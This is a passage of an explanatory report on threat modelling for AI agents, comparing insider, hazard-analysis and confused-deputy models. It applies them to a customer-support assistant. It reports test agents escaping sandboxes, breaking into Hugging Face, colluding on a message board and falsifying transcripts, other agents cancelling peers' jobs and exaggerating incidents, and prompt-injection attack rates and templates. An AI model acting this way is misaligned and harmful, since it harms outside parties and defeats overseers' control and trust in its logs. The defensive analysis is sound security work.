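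OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic action reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research machines.

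Several boundaries failed. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which had internet access to fetch packages. They used the service to make other requests and to leave one another messages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and combined these with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

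An agent that oversteps can begin by misusing a permission and go on to commit an ordinary intrusion. Kanchi cites the break-in as a case where an agent acted "within reach it technically had", but that describes only its beginning. The agents needed no security flaw to send their first messages in May, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the package service. By the time they were running code on Hugging Face's machines, they had got past access controls and were no longer taking permitted actions.

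OpenAI's later tests suggest that the missing safeguards mattered greatly. Using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

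### Medicare files and 122 test runs

In another case from 2026, an agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A threat model should classify such a case by how the agent got in. If the server gives private files to anyone who requests the right address, the agent has found a missing access control. If the agent uses a login it holds for other work, the control is working but the agent has exceeded its authority.

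The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Other tasks or safeguards could easily change that rate, and the clustering of the actions may matter more. If each action had been equally likely to fall in any run, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. So either agents overstep more on some tasks than on others, or an agent that has overstepped once is more likely to do it again. In both cases, the first unsanctioned action is a good reason to stop the run.

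### The agent as an insider

Companies already plan for employees who misuse legitimate access. They divide sensitive jobs between people, watch for unusual behaviour and store logs where the employee can't alter them. Brauchler recommends adding the model to the list of attackers. Planning for an agent as companies plan for insiders goes a little further, because the analyst also considers how the agent might avoid being caught.

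The Hugging Face agents did try to avoid being caught. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some falsified tool calls, all on a small scale. A team that thought of its agents only as unreliable would have little reason to protect the logs from them.

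An analyst would have to adapt the standard safeguard of separation of duties, which assumes that a second person will judge a request independently. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, so the checks between agents had some value, but they weren't reliable.

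The insider model handles the *EAIR* disclosures less well. The specialists gained nothing by disclosing a sealed bid. They opened records they opened every day and answered a colleague's question, so monitoring for suspicious behaviour would probably have found nothing unusual. The insider model also directs attention to the agent's character when the trigger may be the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

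The insider may also be a person. Kanchi points out that someone who controls an agent's list of options could add the action against a peer without changing the permissions. The interference would then appear in the log as the agent's own action. Kanchi calls this "attribution laundering".

### The agent as an unreliable component

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a system could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe, and looks for the causes. All four have examples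 in these cases:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | Staff leave the evaluation running after the June alert |
| Giving it causes a hazard | An agent cancels its peer's job |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A specialist opens the full record before asking anything about the request |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | Agents keep working on tasks that they cannot solve |

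The first example shows an advantage of STPA, which also treats the people above the agent as controllers. An analyst using either of the other two models would study what the agents could do, but might overlook who had the authority to stop them.

STPA applies even when no part of the system breaks. In another of *EAIR*'s experiments, agents in five customer-service roles could each pay one customer up to $20 in compensation, while company policy set a total limit of $40 per quarter. The agents' combined payments exceeded the $40 limit in 47 of 60 runs, although each payment was within the $20 limit. Nothing added up the payments before the next agent paid, which is easy to see on a control diagram.

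The method also catches the exaggerated incidents that got past Kanchi's defences, because raising an incident's severity is unsafe whenever the incident doesn't warrant it, no matter who owns the incident. A controller's mistaken belief about the system can cause an unsafe command. In one case Kanchi mentions, Anthropic's models compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said the models had falsely believed that everything they could reach was in scope.

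However, an analyst can only examine the commands on the diagram. Nobody at OpenAI had drawn an arrow showing its test agents controlling Hugging Face's servers. The analyst might have noticed that the package service connected the sandbox to the internet, but probably would not have predicted what the agents would do with it. The method also doesn't naturally lead an analyst to consider a component that keeps searching for gaps and tells hundreds of others when it finds one. Engineers sometimes rely on two imperfect safeguards because both are unlikely to fail at once, but that reasoning is unsafe when an agent can keep trying until they do.

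### The agent as a deputy with too many rights

The third model treats the agent as a confused deputy, so the analyst ignores its intentions and looks for rights that the agent has but the person it is working for lacks. This works very well for the specialists in *EAIR*. The fix, passing the employee's rights along with the request, is also the standard one for a confused deputy.

At OpenAI, the deputy was the package service. It needed internet access to fetch software, and the agents used that access for other purposes. An analyst looking for deputies would have examined the agents and every service they could call, and would have had good reason to question the shared login. Of the three models, this one would have led the analyst most directly to the boundary that failed first.

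This model becomes less useful once an agent acquires new rights. After the agents took credentials from Hugging Face's machines, a list of the rights OpenAI had granted them no longer described what they could reach. The model is also less useful when the agent is not acting for someone with fewer rights than it has. OpenAI's own staff started the tests, so limiting the agents to the rights of those staff might have removed very little access.

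The deputy model would show that each agent in Kanchi's experiment could cancel the other's jobs, but it would not predict that Sonnet 4.5 would do so in every run under one condition and in none under another. It would miss the exaggerated incidents entirely, because an agent needs permission to set the severity of its own incident.

| Case | Insider | Hazard analysis | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
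| An agent cancels its peer's job | Found, if the analyst considers the reward | Found, with the reward as a possible cause | Found, but not when it is likely |
| An agent exaggerates its own incident | Found, if the analyst considers lying | Found | Missed |
| A specialist discloses restricted fields | Probably missed | Found | Found |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Finds the cooperation and the altered logs | Finds the failure to stop the tests | Finds the package service |

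These entries are judgements made with hindsight. Nobody has given the three models to separate teams before an incident and compared what they predicted.

### Does the analyst need to know the motive?

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August account also gives looking up solutions as a primary reason. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

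The two later accounts both describe agents that already had the answers but believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. To establish this much, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. An analyst assessing an agent before deployment has no such record to study.

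Deciding where to put boundaries does not require knowing an agent's motive. A package service that could fetch only approved packages would have blocked the agents' first route to the internet, whether they were looking for answers or for information about the scoring. OpenAI's guide for companies accordingly calls for controls that still work when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned".

Motive does matter for estimating how often an agent will overstep. In Kanchi's release environment, the agents' written reasoning mentioned the reward or their relative standing in 347 of 396 violations. In the incident queue, 43 of 44 violations came from an agent that was waiting for the shared slot. But an analyst can account for both patterns without deciding what the agent really wanted, because the reward, the list of options and the competition for the slot are all features of the system that anyone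 can inspect. An impossible task that gives the agent no acceptable way to stop is another such feature, and OpenAI now tries to address it in training.

If an agent might falsify its records, the company needs logs that the agent cannot write to, and a reviewer should not rely on the agent's explanation of what it did. The company can take these precautions without first deciding whether its agent is deceptive.

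A check outside the model that blocks internal documents from outgoing mail would stop the support assistant from attaching next year's price list to a reply, whether the assistant was trying to be helpful or following an injected instruction. But if it was trying to be helpful, ordinary questions about prices could trigger the disclosure, so the company should expect many more attempts than if only attackers could cause one.

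## How does a team carry out the analysis and rank what it finds?

The three paths through the support assistant are easy to see once someone has pointed them out. A team looking at its own agent for the first time needs an order of work that leads to such paths. The one below combines the advice in OpenAI's guide with the elements that an adequate description of an agent's access has to contain:

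1. List the agent's tools and the credential behind each.
2. Sort its inputs by who can write them.
3. Draw who can influence the agent and what its accounts may do.
4. List the access paths that exist only because of the agent.
5. Mark the independent boundary on each path, if there is one.
6. Rank the paths.
7. Choose controls and test them against every path.
8. Decide which changes will trigger a new review.

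### Tools, credentials and inputs

The team starts with the tools because it can check them against configuration pages. For each tool, it writes down what the account allows and what the job needs.

| Tool | What the service account allows | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Every message in the support inbox | The message being answered and earlier ones in that exchange |
| Search documents | Every internal document | Documents that help to answer customers |
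| Look up records | Every customer's record | The record of the customer who wrote |
| Send mail | Any address | A reply to that customer |

The assistant needs all four tools, but in every row the account allows much more than the job needs. The right-hand column usually takes longer to fill in, because somebody has to decide what the job is.

The team then sorts the inputs. People other than an input's usual author can often get text into it, so the table needs two columns for writers.

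| Input | Who writes it | Whose text can also end up in it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Anyone | – |
| Employees' questions | Employees | Outsiders, if an employee pastes in a message |
| Internal documents | Employees | Outsiders, if an employee pastes in a complaint |
| Customer records | Billing staff | Customers, who supply their own names and addresses |

If the team trusts each input only as far as the least trusted person in its row, it has to treat all four as text from outsiders. This caution is reasonable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which participants planted instructions in places an attacker could plausibly control, including the message and review fields of a tool's results, comments in code, and advertisements on a web page. However, an outsider can send an email unaided but needs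 an employee's unwitting help to get text into an internal document. The team should record that difference and use it to rank the paths.

### Finding the paths

The drawing needs two kinds of arrow. An influence arrow runs from a person to the assistant if that person's text can reach the model. An authority arrow runs from the assistant to whatever its account can read, change or send.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a similar graph for investigating what an agent has done. The investigator finds where a risk entered, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, then checks attributes such as permission and confirmation. Their tests on four attack scenarios show that the graph can reconstruct known attacks, but not that it would reveal unfamiliar ones. A team can follow the same steps before deployment by starting from each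 thing the assistant can disclose and asking whose text could cause the disclosure.

At the support company there are three kinds of people, two stores of data and two ways for data to leave, which makes twelve combinations. The team compares each with what would be possible without the assistant.

| Whose text steers the assistant | Documents, by mail | Records, by mail | Documents, in an answer | Records, in an answer |
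|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Document path | Customer path | Nothing new | Employee path, if the reader is outside billing |
| Employee outside billing | Nothing new | Employee path, by another exit | Nothing new | Employee path |
| Billing employee | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The table contains the three known paths and two variants of the employee path. In one variant, an employee outside billing asks the assistant to mail a record instead of showing it in the chat. In the other, an instruction in an email makes the assistant include a customer's details in its answer to an employee who didn't ask for them. The assistant can also follow the mail paths without anyone directing it to.

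Next, the team looks for a boundary on each path that would hold regardless of what the model does. The document store and the records system both check the assistant's account, but that account has the rights it needs, so neither check stops the assistant. The mail server will send to any address. If the company has a filter for injected instructions, the team notes it but doesn't count it as a boundary, because the filter can also misinterpret text. OpenAI likewise advises against relying on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically. The support company therefore has no independent boundary on any of the three paths.

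### How often does an injection succeed?

An outsider can exploit the mail paths only if an injection works, so the team will want to know how often injections succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on who attacks and what the testers count.

CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, gave an early demonstration in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The paper describes tests on the AgentDojo benchmark of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models of the time. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the benchmark's office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack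 succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so the earlier rate was low mostly because the old attacks were out of date.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is much larger and more recent. Its 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models running as agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the visible reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that differences in success rates between models did not consistently follow capability, so a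 company can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are a poor guide to what a company would buy today. The way they vary with the counting rule is more useful:

| What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|
| All models, successes per attempt | 3.2% |
| All models, successes per attack submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmful action with an innocent-looking reply | 8.5% |
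| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmful action alone | about 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 45% |

The first two rates differ because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted the promising ones. Dziemian and colleagues obtained the last rate by rerunning a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. Selection had a larger effect in an earlier competition. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attacks and a little over 3% succeeded, but a benchmark that the organisers built from the results had a success rate near 100%.

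For the support company, the rate for the harmful action alone is the closer match. Nobody reads the assistant's mail before it goes out, so an outsider doesn't need an innocent-looking reply. An outsider who copies a published attack may succeed more often than that rate suggests. However, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while a stranger writing to the inbox has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A real outsider could read the assistant's reply and try again.

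### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 1% chance of success, an outsider who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

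| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25, while the formula would have predicted almost 100%. The likely reason is that the 57% was an average over very different tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. As a hypothetical example, if four of the tasks each worked 71% of the time and the fifth never worked, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% after many. An average can therefore hide a task on which repeated attempts don't help the attacker.

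In the competition, too, some scenarios were probably much harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap.

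Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. One participant in the competition found a template for telling the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against one of the more resistant models, the attacks worked on that model at least half the time. After one success, an outsider's next email is therefore much more likely to work than an average attempt. However, the company might notice the first disclosure and shut the assistant down, which would prevent further attempts.

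In an extreme case, an outsider sends 100 copies of one email to a model, and either all of them succeed or none do, with a 1% chance that they all succeed. The chance of at least one success is then 1%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent, but success means 100 disclosures. The expected number of successes is n × p = 1 in both cases. For the price list, the team should care most about the chance of at least one success, since an outsider needs the list only once. For customer records, the number of successes matters too, because each can expose another customer.

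### Scoring the document path with CVSS and AIVSS

Many security teams already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each a score from 0 to 10. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used it when they gave EchoLeak such different scores. An analyst who scores the document path has to treat the assistant's susceptibility to injection as the flaw, and then choose values such as these, from the list in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*:

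| Metric | Value for the document path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges required | None | Anyone may write to the inbox |
| User interaction | None | The assistant replies without help |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High or none | Depends on whether the document store counts as part of the assistant |
| Confidentiality, subsequent system | None or high | The reverse of the row above |
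| Integrity and availability | None | The outsider only obtains a copy |

CVSS scores harm to the flawed system separately from harm to the systems behind it, so the analyst has to decide where the assistant ends, and two careful analysts could choose differently. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, a security vendor's article, also criticises CVSS for inconsistent scoring between analysts and for handling chains of weaknesses badly. The second criticism applies to the document path, which is a chain of steps with no single faulty step.

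The values describe how bad a successful attack would be and what it requires, but not how often an injection works or how many people will try one. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the basic score alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, lets an analyst adjust that score for known threats and for the organisation's circumstances. If the analyst skips this adjustment, the score reflects the worst case for both.

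OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adds to it. The latest version we found, v0.8, is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The analyst rates ten factors that can amplify the risk, and the score also includes a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. Lakera, writing about an earlier version, lists autonomy, memory, interaction between agents and non-determinism among the amplifying factors.

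On the document path, the support assistant would rate high for autonomy, because it sends mail without asking anyone. It would also rate fairly high for non-determinism, because the same email may work one day and fail the next. It would rate low for memory, because it stores nothing between tasks, and for interaction between agents, because it works alone. AIVSS therefore records facts about the assistant that the CVSS values leave out, and the team can enter a new control under the factor for mitigations.

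These additions help less when the team compares paths. The four factors Lakera names describe the agent, and all three paths run through the same agent. If the team rates the factors once for the assistant, every path's score rises, and the order still depends mostly on the underlying CVSS values. The factors would be more useful for comparing the support assistant with, say, a coding agent.

OWASP's document also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which rank things without fixing the distances between them. A factor rated 1.0 isn't necessarily twice as serious as one rated 0.5, so arithmetic on such ratings can make them look more precise than they are. Howard and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2003 with sums that did not "type check". A team can reasonably use either score to place the assistant in an existing queue of security work, but neither is enough to decide which of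 the assistant's paths to close first.

### Ranking the three paths

A list of general threats doesn't settle that either. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works, gives each threat to language-model systems a severity level, and notes which kinds of system it applies to. This can help a team discard threats that don't apply to its own system. At the support company, however, the same kind of threat, prompt injection, can either leak a price list or give a customer's details to a stranger.

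The team can rank the paths by who can start each one, what has to go wrong, and how bad and permanent the result would be.

| Rank | Path | Who can start it | What has to go wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer path | Anyone | An injection succeeds | A stranger gets a customer's details, possibly many times over |
| 2 | Employee path | Any employee outside billing | Nothing | A colleague sees a record they should not |
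| 3 | Document path | Anyone | An injection succeeds | A stranger gets next year's prices |

The customer path comes first because it harms people who had no part in the exchange, the company can't recall the email, and an outsider can repeat the attack on one customer after another. OpenAI's guide advises teams to look for outcomes that are irreversible, costly or regulated, and a leak of customers' details may be all three. The employee path comes second. It will occur in ordinary use, perhaps every day, but the record stays with an employee. The document path comes last only because the store holds nothing more sensitive than the price list. If an employee had saved a list of passwords there, this path would probably come first.

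The team should check how much this order depends on the attack success rate. The customer path and the document path both start with an injected email, so a change in the rate moves both up or down together without changing their order. This is only roughly true, because CAISI found that some malicious tasks succeed much more often than others.

The order of the customer path and the employee path is less certain. If outsiders send 200 hostile emails a year, the company should expect two disclosures a year at a 1% success rate, or one every five years at 0.1%. Employees' ordinary questions might disclose hundreds of records in the same period, so at the lower rate the team could reasonably put the employee path first. The team should note this uncertainty next to the ranking, since readers would otherwise take all three places as equally firm.

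### Testing approval of outgoing mail

A company that finds these paths may first consider having a person approve each email before the assistant sends it. The team tests this control by following every path again with the approver in place.

Requiring approval for emails leaves the employee path open, because the assistant shows the record in its answer to the employee without sending an email. Approval applies only when the employee asks for the record by email.

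The document path and the customer path now depend on the approver. A draft with another customer's balance looks the same as a draft with the right one, so the approver would have to open the record and compare names. A price list is easier to notice, but the approver has to know which year's prices are still secret. An outsider can also ask the assistant to hide the information, such as inside a long web address, as in EchoLeak.

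The competition gives some reason to worry about an approver who relies on the assistant's own account of what it did. Each of the 8,648 successful attacks had to meet its scenario's criteria, which almost always included hiding the attack from the user. Dziemian and colleagues add that an agent's full log could reveal the manipulation in principle, but is usually too long and complex for a person to inspect effectively. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource involved and the destination. The support company would show its approver the draft email, the name on the record the assistant opened and the address the email will be sent to.

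An approver who catches nine in ten bad drafts would reduce a 1% success rate to 0.1%. If attempts are independent, an outsider would then need about 1,000 emails, instead of 100, for a 63% chance of at least one success. A persistent sender could still get through, and the approver may become less careful after months of harmless drafts.

The main drawback of approving every reply is the time it takes. If the assistant writes 400 replies a day and each takes a minute to check, approval takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one person's working day. Customers who write at night wait until morning. The company could require approval only when the assistant opened a document or a record to write the reply, but most useful replies need one or the other.

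### Testing the requester's own rights

The company could instead have the assistant act with the rights of the employee who starts the task. Ordinary software would attach the employee's identity to each request, and the records system would check that identity.

This closes the employee path however the employee words the question, while a billing clerk still gets an answer. It also closes the variant by mail and the one in which an outsider's email causes the assistant to include a record in its answer, because the assistant cannot open the record.

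Incoming mail is harder, because an outsider has no rights in the company for the assistant to use. If the assistant keeps its service account for answering mail, both mail paths stay unchanged. If the company instead requires an employee to start each reply, the model still receives the outsider's text but now acts with that employee's rights. An injected instruction can then reach every customer record if a billing clerk starts the reply. If anyone else does, it can reach only the documents, though those include the price list.

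The control therefore limits the customer path to replies that billing clerks start, but leaves the document path open no matter who starts the reply. The control also gives a dishonest employee a way around the records system. She can write to the support inbox from a private address, include an instruction to look up a customer, and wait for a clerk to start the reply.

| Path | Approval of outgoing mail | Requester's own rights | Both |
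|---|---|---|---|
| Document path | Depends on the approver | Open | Depends on the approver |
| Customer path | Depends on the approver | Open when a billing clerk starts the reply | Depends on the approver when a clerk starts the reply, otherwise closed |
| Employee path | Open | Closed | Closed |

The control has little effect on employees' questions. Staff outside billing lose answers they were never entitled to, though some will have come to rely on them. The loss is greater for email, because the company bought the assistant mostly to answer people unattended, and it can no longer do that. Billing clerks may also become a bottleneck. If half of all emails need a record and a quarter of support staff work in billing, that quarter has to start half of the replies.

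### Choosing controls

The first table in the analysis shows where the account allows more than the job needs, which points to boundaries that are easier to put in place. The assistant can use an employee's own access rights when answering that employee's questions, and narrower rights when handling mail. Following the principle of least agency, software could use the sender's address to choose the one record the assistant sees. The assistant's searches could also be limited to documents the company has cleared for customers. An injected instruction could then still make the assistant write a strange reply, but it could not give the assistant access to the price list or anyone else's details.

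This arrangement also has drawbacks. An outsider may be able to forge a customer's address. Somebody has to sort the documents and keep them sorted. A person has to handle questions that need an internal document or come from an unknown address. The company can measure the last of these before committing, by counting how many of last month's emails the restricted assistant could still have answered.

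Another option is software that checks each of the agent's actions against what the user asked for. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a defence that works out which tool calls a request permits before the agent reads any outside text, then compares the agent's actual calls with that plan. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, this reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it completed 69%, compared with 64%, 52% and 48% under three rival defences with similar security.

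These are the developers' own results, and AgentDojo is the benchmark on which CAISI's new attacks did much better than the old ones. The method is also a poor fit for the support assistant. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that only affect the text of an answer, and the employee path ends with that kind of effect. They also exclude cases where the user has told the agent to do what an email says, and answering customers' emails comes close to that.

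Whichever controls the company chooses, the team should test the boundary separately from the model. It can put a dummy price list and a dummy customer into the systems, then send an email with instructions asking for them. But if the model refuses, the boundary goes untested. A tester should also make the forbidden tool calls directly, as if an injection had already succeeded, and confirm that the document store and the records system reject them. OpenAI recommends testing normal work at the same time, since a control that blocks legitimate tasks may lead employees to use tools that nobody oversees.

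### When to repeat the analysis

OpenAI's guide calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. A tool can also change without the company deciding to change it. For example, an update may let a read-only connector write, and the guide recommends keeping the new action switched off until its owner has reviewed it. For the support company, some changes outside the assistant also matter.

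| Change | What the team does again |
|---|---|
| A tool gains an action, or the assistant gains a tool | The whole analysis, from the list of tools |
| Suppliers may now add files to the document store | The sorting of inputs and the search for paths |
| The company lets all employees open customer records | The comparison with and without the assistant |
| The vendor replaces the model | The injection tests and the ranking |
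| The assistant starts to remember earlier conversations | The sorting of inputs, since old text can now affect new tasks |
| Approvers accept every draft for a month | The test of approval, with planted bad drafts |

A new model usually leaves the paths unchanged, because it changes neither the accounts nor who can write to the inbox, but it may well raise or lower the success rate of injections. A change to the access rules can remove the employee path without changing how the assistant behaves.

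A disclosure should also trigger a review, and so should a blocked attempt, which shows that somebody has found the path. The team must therefore log both what the assistant tried to do and what happened. The team should agree in advance on who can stop the assistant and who can cancel its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate jobs, because ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.
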